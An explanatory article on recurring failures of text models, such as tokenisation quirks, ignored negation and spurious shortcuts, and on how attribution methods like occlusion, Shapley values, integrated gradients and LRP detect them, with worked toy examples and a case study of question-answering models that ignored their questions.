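# Recurring failures of text models and how well attribution methods catch them before release

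## How a text model reads its input and where it goes wrong

A text model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces either a label for it, such as "positive review", or more text. Developers have known about some of these models' mistakes for years. A misspelled word can lead to a wrong answer, shuffling a sentence or adding "not" may leave the answer unchanged, and the answer may depend on a word that only happened to appear with it in the training data. Attribution methods score each part of the input, or of the model's internal state, by how much it contributed to the output. Developers use these methods, along with other tools, to look for such mistakes before they release a model.

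How well that works depends a good deal on where in the model the mistake arises. Nearly all current text models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer processes text in a fixed series of steps, which the short sentence "The food is not poor" can illustrate.

### From text to tokens

A transformer works on numbers and has no direct access to letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number in the list. Early tokenisers used whole words and replaced any word missing from the list with the same "unknown" marker. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) points out that this lost the word's content. Using single characters as tokens avoids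 the problem but makes the input very long, so processing it takes a lot of computation.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced the usual compromise, which adapts byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The developer has to choose only the number of merges. The paper's toy text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a marker (here "·") at the end of each word. The pairs e-s, s-t and t-· are the most frequent, with nine occurrences each, and "es" becomes the first new token. The next merges produce "est" and "est·", then "lo" and "low", and after ten merges the vocabulary holds the 11 starting symbols plus 10 longer ones. The tokeniser can now write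 "lowest", which never occurs in the text, as "low" followed by "est·".

Byte-pair encoding is still the de facto standard for large language models, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). Many current versions start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any text. Vocabularies have grown from 30,000 tokens in Google's BERT (2018) to more than 256,000 in its Gemma 3, and a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens. "The food is not poor." consists of common words, so it would typically become six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

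Merges are based on frequency rather than meaning, so some words split in odd places. The same word can also be written in tokens in several valid ways. "Unbelievable" may be one token or the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable", and "February" has a different token number when a space precedes it. Ayoobi and colleagues describe a resulting error in which a model told to replace "unbelievable" with another word writes the same word as three tokens, changing the token numbers but not the text. Tokens also hide spelling, which is a common but disputed explanation when a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", the stock example in *CharBench* by Uzan and Pinter (2026).

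Unfamiliar words cause trouble at the same step. A modern tokeniser can encode any misspelling, but it may split the word into fragments that seldom occur together in the training text. A sentiment classifier may therefore label a tweet differently when "thanks" becomes "thakns", an example from *Beyond Accuracy* by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020).

### From tokens to vectors

Next the model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table. This row of numbers is the token's embedding. In the original transformer, each row held 512 numbers. The rows start random, and training adjusts them as the tokens appear in text, until tokens with similar uses have similar rows.

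A token that rarely appears gets very little of this adjustment. Merging can leave such tokens in the vocabulary. In the toy example, "es", "est", "lo", "ne" and "new" no longer occur in the text after the ten merges, because later merges absorbed every instance into longer tokens. Sennrich and colleagues found a real case in "safeguar", whose every occurrence had been merged into "safeguard". Glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but barely appeared in its training data, can cause bizarre answers. When researchers asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome", it gave an answer about curry.

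### Order and attention

So far each vector describes one token in isolation. "Poor" has the same embedding in "not poor" as in "very poor". Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. From each position's vector the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between positions *i* and *j* is the product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by the square root of their length:

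*s*<sub>ij</sub> = *q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*

The softmax function turns position *i*'s scores into weights that add up to one, and the output at *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If "not" has a large weight at "poor", the output at "poor" includes some information about the negation. The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each of its six layers, and after each attention step a small network processed every position separately.

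The attention formula uses the tokens' vectors but not their positions in the sentence. Li (2026) shows in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, as a result, Attn(*PX*) = *P* Attn(*X*), where *X* is the list of input vectors and *P* is any reordering of it. Shuffling the input therefore produces the same output vectors, shuffled in the same way. Without position information, a classifier that reads its answer from a fixed marker at the start could not distinguish "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" from "Is Ethan hurting Sean?".

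Designers therefore supply position separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector, built from sine and cosine waves, to each embedding. Most open models since 2022 instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so the score between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them. In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) notes that a model can work out positions from this restriction alone.

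In the failure called ignored order, a model has information about word positions but doesn't use it, so it still treats the two questions about Sean and Ethan as duplicates. Negation can fail in a similar way. "Poor" by itself is a strong sign of a complaint, so the model will classify "The food is not poor" as a negative review unless attention carries "not" to the position where the verdict forms and later layers act on it.

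### From the last state to logits

After the last layer, the model multiplies one of the final vectors by a table of weights to get a raw score, or logit, for every possible output. A sentiment classifier may have two logits. A generative model has one for each token in its vocabulary and uses them to pick the next token. Softmax converts logits to probabilities. For example, logits of 2.0 for "negative" and 0.5 for "positive" become about 82% and 18%. Adding the same amount to both logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the two. So it often makes more sense to ask what widened the gap than what raised a single logit.

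Training reinforces whatever raises the logit of the right answer, including shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on data in which "Spielberg" appeared mostly in favourable reviews. The classifier labelled a review positive even though it called him a great spinner of yarns who "this time" just "didn't do it for me". A shortcut can be in the embeddings, the attention weights or the final table, and is usually in more than one of them.

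### Classifiers then, generative models now

Much of the early work on attribution for text concerns the fine-tuned classifiers that were standard from about 2018 to 2022. These classifiers were built on BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its developers first trained it on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. A user then added a small output layer, with one row of weights per label, and retrained the whole network on labelled examples of a single task. With two labels, the smaller version of BERT needed only 1,536 new weights in addition to its existing 110 million, and the retraining took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips. Each task had its own retrained copy of the network, which could have its own faults.

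Today's generative models do all these tasks with one set of weights. The user describes the task in the prompt, and the model generates the answer token by token. Findings about one kind of model may not hold for the other, probably mainly because their training data differ. Suppose that in a collection of question pairs, the duplicates nearly always share most of their words. A classifier retrained on that collection can do well by comparing words and ignoring their order. A generative model has learned from far more varied text, in which the next word often does depend on order, so it may not learn the same shortcut, though it may learn others. The examples above from Ribeiro and colleagues are failures of systems from 2019 and 2020, so they are poor evidence of what a frontier model does in 2026.

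In BERT, every position can attend to every other, so the vector at "not" can take in information from "poor" and vice versa. In a generative model, "not" cannot attend to "poor" because "poor" comes later, so the model can combine the two only at "poor" or after it.

The difference in output matters even more for attribution. A classifier makes one decision among a few labels, so it is obvious which decision to explain. An answer of 200 tokens involves 200 decisions, each among the whole vocabulary, and the one that went wrong may come long before the word that looks wrong. Token-level findings may also not hold for the next version of the same product, because a new tokeniser can remove a split that caused trouble in the old one. Anthropic changed the tokeniser when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes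 the company's figure that the same input can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

### Checking a model before release

The oldest check is an accuracy test. The developer sets aside some of the labelled examples, trains the model on the rest and counts how many of the held-out examples it gets right. Ribeiro and colleagues object that held-out examples tend to contain the same biases as the training data. If "Spielberg" goes with praise in both sets, a model that treats the name as a sign of praise gets a higher test score. A single percentage also doesn't show where the errors are.

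Behavioural tests get round this with inputs that someone wrote or edited for the purpose. The simplest is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in a single respect, such as "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor". If the answer stays the same when the edit ought to change it, the model is overstable on that point. CheckList, the method and software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, organises such tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, among them vocabulary, negation, word roles and robustness to typos, and the columns are three types of test:

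- A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with ten entries in each slot gives 1,000 of them.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a typo or a different city, and checks that the answer holds.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. After the addition of "You are lame." a tweet to an airline should not come out as more positive.

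The invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, and none of the three requires access to the model's internals, so a customer can run them on a company's closed system. A team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found new bugs with CheckList. In a separate trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. Any claim for attribution as a way of finding failures should be judged against these tests, which take fairly little effort. However, behavioural tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a failed test does not show the cause.

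Inspecting a model means examining the computation between its inputs and outputs, as most attribution methods do. This generally requires the model's weights. Only the makers of a closed model have its weights, so outside researchers mostly work on open-weight models.

### Detecting, confirming and explaining

Attribution can do three different jobs in this process, and a method that is good at one may be useless for another.

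Detecting means finding a failure that nobody suspected, by looking at attributions for ordinary inputs and noticing signs of a problem. Confirming means using attribution to support or reject a suspicion, such as that a classifier ignores "not". Explaining means identifying which part of the input or the model produced a failure that is already known, usually because a test or a user revealed it.

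Wang and colleagues' procedure fairly clearly separates detecting suspect words from confirming them. It first ranks the words in a set of reviews by the attention the classifier gives them. It then compares this ranking with one for a different kind of review, assuming that "good" should matter everywhere and "Spielberg" only for films. This produces a list of suspect words without needing a hypothesis about any particular word. But the list still includes words such as "delicious", which is legitimately important in restaurant reviews. The last step is therefore a behavioural test that replaces each suspect word with near-synonyms and measures the change in accuracy. In one review of a kitchen product, this test confirmed the suspicion about "bread", since replacing it with "loaf" changed the classification from negative to positive.

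Detection is the hardest of the jobs, because an attribution method returns scores for every input, most of which the model handles well, and someone has to notice that a particular set of scores is wrong. Any reader would find a large score on "Spielberg" odd. But if the model ignored negation, the sign would be a small score on "not", and a reader who was not already thinking about negation could easily see "poor" highlighted in a complaint about food and find nothing wrong.

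## How attribution methods score the parts of an input

Whether "not" gets a large or a small score depends on the attribution method as well as on the model. A sentiment model with only two inputs is enough to show why. Suppose it reads the phrase "not good". Let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if a blank takes its place, let *g* do the same for "good", and let the model's output be

*F*(*n*, *g*) = *g* − 2*ng*

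where a positive output means praise. "Good" scores 1, "not" by itself scores 0, a blank phrase scores 0 and "not good" scores −1, so this model handles negation correctly. A second model, *F* = *g*, ignores negation and gives "not good" a score of 1. In a real model each word would be a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the methods work in the same way.

### Removing words

Occlusion is the simplest method. A developer replaces one token with a blank, runs the model again and records the change in its output:

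φ<sub>i</sub> = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without token *i*)

Blanking "not" leaves "good", which scores 1, so occlusion gives "not" −1 − 1 = −2. Blanking "good" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "good" gets −1 − 0 = −1. The two attributions add up to −3, although the output is −1, because removing either word removes the term −2*ng*, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion needs one extra run per token and no access to the model's internals.

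LIME, which dates from 2016, involves blanking several words at once. The developer makes many copies of the input, blanks a random selection of tokens in each, runs the model on all of them and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the tokens present. The attributions are the coefficients φ<sub>i</sub> that minimise

Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − φ<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>]²

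Here *z* records which tokens a copy keeps, and the weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. "Not good" has four versions. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is 0.5 − *n*, which gives "not" −1 and "good" 0. This formula predicts −0.5 for the full phrase instead of −1, because no linear formula can reproduce the product *ng*. As the weight of the blank phrase approaches zero, the attributions approach −2 and −1, the same as occlusion. The attributions therefore depend on which copies the developer treats as close.

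Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are tokens. Start from a blank input, add the tokens one at a time, and note how much each changes the output when it arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*F*(*S* and *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

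Here *d* is the number of tokens, *S* ranges over every set of tokens that excludes *i*, and the factorial term is the fraction of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*. Two words have two possible orders. If "not" is added first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the output from 0 to −1. If "good" is added first, it adds 1, and "not" then subtracts 2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", which add up to the output of −1.

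Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions together. The values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and the blank input (completeness). Interchangeable tokens get equal values, a token that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's values (linearity). The formula is slow to compute because it uses the model's output for every subset of tokens, and 20 tokens have more than a million subsets. In practice, developers use SHAP, a family of methods that mostly estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. One of them, KernelSHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights, and it gives exact Shapley values if it includes every subset.

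### Following the gradient

With access to the model's weights, a developer can compute the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

φ<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> × ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>

In the example, the slope is −2*g* for "not" and 1 − 2*n* for "good". At the full phrase these are −2 and −1, the same as the occlusion scores. They match because the toy output changes at a constant rate when only one input changes, which is rarely true of a real network. For a real token, the developer multiplies each number in the embedding by its own slope and adds up the products. The method takes very little compute because one forward and one backward pass cover every token.

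Gradient times input has a weakness, which is that the slope describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input scores *x* at zero, even though the output would be 0 without it. Text models can have the same problem when several words have already pushed the output close to its limit.

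Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input:

φ<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

The developer picks a neutral baseline, divides the line from the baseline to the input into equal steps, averages the gradients at those steps and multiplies the average by the input's distance from the baseline. In the flat function, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the rest, so *x* = 2 gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In "not good" with a blank baseline, *n* and *g* rise together from 0 to 1, so *n* = *g* = α. The slope for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The slope for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0 because it is positive in the first half and negative in the second.

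The exact attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so a developer can check the computed sum to see whether they used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of this difference, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result for "not good", but they don't always agree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of these results over the other "somewhat subjective".

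### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the tokens. The basic rule makes the division proportional:

*R*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> *z*<sub>kj</sub>) *R*<sub>j</sub>

*R*<sub>j</sub> is the relevance, or share of the output, that has reached unit *j*, and *z*<sub>ij</sub> is unit *i*'s contribution to unit *j*, equal to *i*'s value times the weight of the connection. No relevance is lost between layers, so the final shares add up to the output.

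The proportional rule works for sums, but transformers also multiply computed quantities together, as when attention weights multiply value vectors. Suppose a network computes the toy score as the sum of *g* and −2*ng*. The rule gives these two parts relevances of 1 and −2. If a second rule splits the product's −2 equally between its two words, "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 1 − 1 = 0, as with Shapley values. Another network could compute a weight, 1 − 2*n*, and multiply "good" by it, much as attention does. It would give every phrase the same score as the first network, but the same two rules would now give "not" −1, "good" −0.5 and the constant 1 the remaining 0.5. If the second rule instead held the weight fixed and assigned all the relevance to the value, "good" would get the whole −1 and "not" would get nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model ignored negation.

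Sundararajan and colleagues think two networks that compute the same function should have the same attributions, so they regard such differences in attribution as a fault. That seems right for questions about a model's behaviour, but someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer may have good reason to want the attributions to differ.

AttnLRP is a version of LRP with rules for attention and the other non-linear parts of a transformer. Unlike the original LRP, it does not keep the total relevance exactly constant from layer to layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP to study errors on standard benchmarks because earlier tests had found it the most faithful method for input tokens in transformers. A developer can compute it as a modified gradient times input in a single backward pass, which matters for prompts with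 thousands of tokens.

Attention weights can be misleading as attribution scores because information also reaches the output by other routes, and a model can often produce nearly the same output with quite different attention weights.

### Why the methods disagree

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −2 | −1 | −3 | Effect of blanking this word alone |
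| Gradient × input | −2 | −1 | −3 | Slope at the full phrase |
| LIME, equal weights | −1 | 0 | −1 | Coefficient in the best linear fit to all four versions |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | −1 | 0 | −1 | Average slope between the blank and the full phrase |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The −2 for "not" measures the effect of deleting the word, and the −1 measures its share of the difference from a blank phrase. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that every one of them depends on choices such as what counts as a missing word and which altered inputs are relevant. A disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if those choices are the same.

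For the model that ignores negation, *F* = *g*, every method in the table gives "not" a score of 0 and "good" a score of 1. Anyone who checks the score on "not" can therefore distinguish the two models with any of these methods. The score on "good" is easier to misread. Its Shapley value in the correct model is 0, which makes the word look irrelevant, but "good" raises the output by 1 when it is added before "not" and lowers it by 1 when it is added after.

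The baseline alone can change the result. If integrated gradients start from "good" instead of a blank, only "not" changes along the line, so it gets −2 and "good" gets 0. If they start from "not", "good" gets −1 and "not" gets 0. Both results are complete, but the scores are for different comparisons. Someone who saw only the highlighted words could not tell which comparison was made.

A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images. Text has no equivalent, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least important input. They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. Others use a padding token or average over many real texts. Shapley values involve the same choice, because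 removing a word can mean replacing it with a blank, a word drawn at random from the data, or a word that fits the rest of the sentence. These replacements can give different values when words depend on one another, as they do in nearly all text.

### Why this token and not that one

Much of what raises one token's logit raises others too, so contrastive attribution explains the gap between two logits. Tan and colleagues write it as

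Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token) = *h* · (*w*<sub>wrong</sub> − *w*<sub>right</sub>)

where *h* is the final vector at the position before the error and each *w* is a token's column in the output table. Any of the methods above can then attribute Δℓ.

The toy model shows what this removes. Suppose "good" raises both logits of a classifier by 4, perhaps because it signals that a verdict is due. Suppose also that *F* is the positive logit minus the negative logit, with half of *F* added to the positive logit and half subtracted from the negative one. For "not good", the positive logit is then 3.5 and the negative logit is 4.5. The Shapley values for the negative logit alone are 4 for "good" and 0.5 for "not", which makes "good" look like the main reason for the negative verdict. For the negative logit minus the positive logit, the values are 0 for "good" and 1 for "not".

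The method needs a specific alternative to the token the model wrote, and a badly chosen one produces a poor explanation. An alternative is easy to find when a model writes "Paris" instead of "Rome", but an essay with a weak argument may have no single wrong token.

### Attribution inside the model

Highlighted tokens don't show what the model did with them. To study that, developers attribute outputs to internal states, often to sparse-autoencoder features. These are directions that a second, smaller network finds in a model's internal state, and they often match a recognisable concept. Occlusion would work on features too. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) defines a feature's effect as the change in loss when its average value over many prompts replaces its actual value. The loss is lower when the model assigns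 a given answer a higher probability, so a rise means that the feature had been favouring that answer. But each feature would need its own run, and OpenAI, where Dupre la Tour and Mossing work, typically uses about two million features.

They therefore use a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole replacement:

δ<sub>i,t</sub> = −(∇*L*<sub>t</sub> · *d*<sub>i</sub>) × ((*a*<sub>t</sub> − *ā*) · *d*<sub>i</sub>)

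*L* is the loss, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the model's internal state at token *t*, *ā* is the average of that state, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the feature's direction. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient ∇*L*<sub>t</sub> at every token, and scoring each feature then takes only simple arithmetic. The gradient alone would pick out features that could change the answer, including inactive ones, so the second factor restricts the result to features that were unusually active.

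This is gradient times input applied inside the model with a different baseline, and it has the same weakness when the slope is flat. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over all the tokens of a prompt, then subtract the result for a normal answer from the result for an unwanted answer to the same prompt. This serves the same purpose as contrasting two logits, but it compares whole answers. Because the formula is only an estimate, they check the highest-scoring features by steering. They add or subtract a feature's direction while the model runs and observe whether the model's answers change.

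An attribution graph records the connections between these internal parts as well as the parts' scores. In the version that Tan and colleagues use, each node is the model's state at one token and layer, and each edge is the relevance that LRP passes from one node to another in the layer below. For "not good", the graph might show the layer at which information from "not" reaches the position of "good". A single backward pass gives the nodes' scores, but computing the edges in principle takes a separate pass for every node. Tan and colleagues make this practical by processing many nodes at once and dropping those with little relevance.

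Other attribution graphs use sparse features as nodes. The features come from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and replace parts of the model. These graphs are easier to interpret because a node can correspond to a concept. But they take far more compute, usually cover only short prompts, and need a new set of transcoders for each model.

Attribution to training examples is a separate problem. It scores the documents a model was trained on by estimating how the output would change if one had been left out of training. Input attribution could show that "Spielberg" raised the score of a film review, while attribution to training examples might identify the favourable reviews from which the model learned to associate the name with praise.

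### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. It can be plausible without being faithful. For the model that ignores negation, highlighting "not" in bright red would look sensible to most readers but would be false. Comparing attributions with the words people have marked as important therefore measures plausibility, and a faithful attribution may score badly if the model uses the wrong words.

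The true attributions for a large model are unknown, so most tests measure how its output changes when words are removed. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score for its verdict when the words with the highest attributions are deleted, and sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept. In "not good", deleting "not" moves the output from −1 to 1, so the word does well on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "not" gives 0, so it isn't sufficient for the negative verdict. A deletion curve plots the model's score for its original verdict as words are removed one at a time, starting with the highest attribution. A faster drop indicates a better attribution.

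Infidelity, another measure, compares the change that the attributions predict with the actual change:

E[(Σ<sub>i in I</sub> φ<sub>i</sub> − (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *I*)))²]

The average E is over a chosen set of deletions *I*. If each deletion removes one word, occlusion has zero error for "not good", because it measures the effect of removing one word at a time, while Shapley values are off by 1 for each word. If the deletion removes both words, Shapley values are exactly right, and occlusion predicts a change of −3 when the real change is −1. A faithfulness test therefore depends on which deletions are chosen, as an attribution method does, and may favour a method that makes the same choice.

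Deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they also leave out much of what a developer sees. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) proposes a variant of integrated gradients for image models, where changes to an image that are too small to see can drastically alter an attribution without affecting the classification. The variant was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method on average, but only 0.44% better on tests based on ranking.

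A score may also fall after a deletion because the text with gaps is unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separated errors of the model, errors of the attribution method and side effects of altering the input, so they derived a method from conditions like completeness instead. One response to this problem is to retrain the model on text without the highlighted words, but this takes a lot of compute and tests a new model instead of the original. Another is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that the correct attribution is known in advance.

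A check that takes less compute replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the attributions barely change, they can't explain what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey write that guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed this check, while integrated gradients passed. But passing shows only that the attributions depend on the model in some way.

Even a faithful attribution only describes how the model uses its input, not how the input relates to the right answer. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP all give importance to variables that have no statistical link to the right answer. A model may use such a variable to cancel noise in another one. A high score therefore doesn't show that a word predicts the label, though this is less of a problem for debugging. For example, "not" might be equally common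 in good and bad reviews, so it wouldn't predict the verdict by itself, but a model has to use it to read "not good" correctly.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked whether a user can infer a model's behaviour from its attributions, such as whether a slight increase in one input would raise or lower the output. They proved that for any complete and linear method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, the user's inference may be no better than a random guess.

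The proof assumes a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks easily can. It also assumes that the inputs can take many values and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. For example, suppose a model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 1. But the output could have risen steadily between those points, or it could have climbed to 1.5 and be falling when the input reaches 1. A small further increase in the input raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, yet the attribution is the same. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

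A similar ambiguity arises for words that are simply present or absent, although they don't meet the condition about many values. A third model, *F* = −*n*, treats "not" as a sign of a complaint and ignores "good". For "not good", both Shapley values and integrated gradients from a blank baseline give −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", the same attributions as for the model that handles negation correctly. Occlusion distinguishes the two models, giving −1 and 0 for the shortcut and −2 and −1 for the correct model. Running both models on the single word "good" also distinguishes them.

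The theorems show that attributions can fail in this way, but not how often trained networks resemble the models in the proof. Complete attributions still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, for users who want that division. In a linear model, attributions do determine behaviour. Plain gradients are not complete, but they remain informative about very small changes because they don't depend on a distant baseline.

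Even with the defence, we can't generally infer from a word's high score that the model would behave differently without it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which they found could beat more complex attribution methods. For negation, this is nearly the same as testing minimal pairs.

### Evidence from language models

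Internal features offer a more direct test, because researchers can change a feature and measure the effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found more features that could steer a model's behaviour when they selected those with the highest attribution differences than when they selected features by how much their activity differed between two models. This supports using first-order attribution to choose candidates, but it doesn't show that the ranking among them was right.

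Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, obtained less encouraging results with GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They took 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features from one of its layers and trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient method to attribute the probes' outputs to the features. To measure the features' real effects, they changed one feature at a time and recorded the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

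For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 over 116 features. But scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and their correlation with the direction of those effects, towards "wonderful" or "awful", was indistinguishable from zero. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful. These scores were averages over 2,000 sentences, and SHAP did somewhat better on direction when the researchers scored each sentence separately.

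Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The attributions explained the probes, but the effects were measured on GPT-2 itself, which may not use the features in the same way. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because the language model is what people want to understand, but it makes the test harsher than comparing the attributions with the probes' own behaviour. The results also cover only one small, old model and one task, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

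Another experiment tested two kinds of edit, with 100 minimal pairs for each. When the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's output had moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to stand out.

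## Question-answering models that ignored the question

An attribution of doubtful faithfulness can still be useful if it suggests an input to test, since running the model on that input shows whether the suspicion was right. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) built an early debugging workflow on this idea. They attributed a model's answers to the words of the questions, looked for words whose scores seemed too high or too low, wrote new inputs to exploit the pattern, and measured how far accuracy fell.

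"Did the Model Understand the Question?" applied integrated gradients, an attribution method, to three models that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text respectively. These now-historical models were specialised networks from 2017 or 2018, each built for a single task. The image model read its questions with an LSTM, an older design that takes in words one after another. The baseline replaced the question with padding but kept the image, table or passage the same, so the scores measured only the question's influence.

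### Questions about images

The image model chose among the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. It answered 61.1% of the validation questions correctly, when the best system at the time got 66.7%. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions, and "symmetrical", which is essential to the question, was not among them. The model still answered "very" when Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

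The same pattern appeared in other questions, where the words with the highest attributions were mostly ones like "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while nouns often had very low scores. The researchers devised an overstability test to measure how little of the question the model needed. They ranked words by how often each had the highest attribution in a question, deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question and measured accuracy again. With "color" as the only remaining word, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy.

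The model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty. It still answered about 27% of the questions correctly from the image, perhaps helped by a few answers that are common for any image. The word "color" added only a little to this. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspected that the model used such words to work out the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then chose one of that type to suit the image.

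They also replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attributions, such as "tweet" or "childhood". The model kept 75.6% of the answers it had originally gotten right. Many of the new questions must have been nonsense, and the model had to pick one of its 3,000 answers anyway, so this figure measures how insensitive the model was to the subject more than how often it was wrong. They didn't test high-attribution nouns for comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the attributions themselves.

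The best evidence comes from adding phrases that don't change a question's meaning. The researchers wrote three prefixes using generic words with high attributions, and three control prefixes using words with low attributions. In the combined rows below, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with each of the three prefixes.

| Prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
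| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| These three combined | 19% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| Three controls combined | 46.9% |

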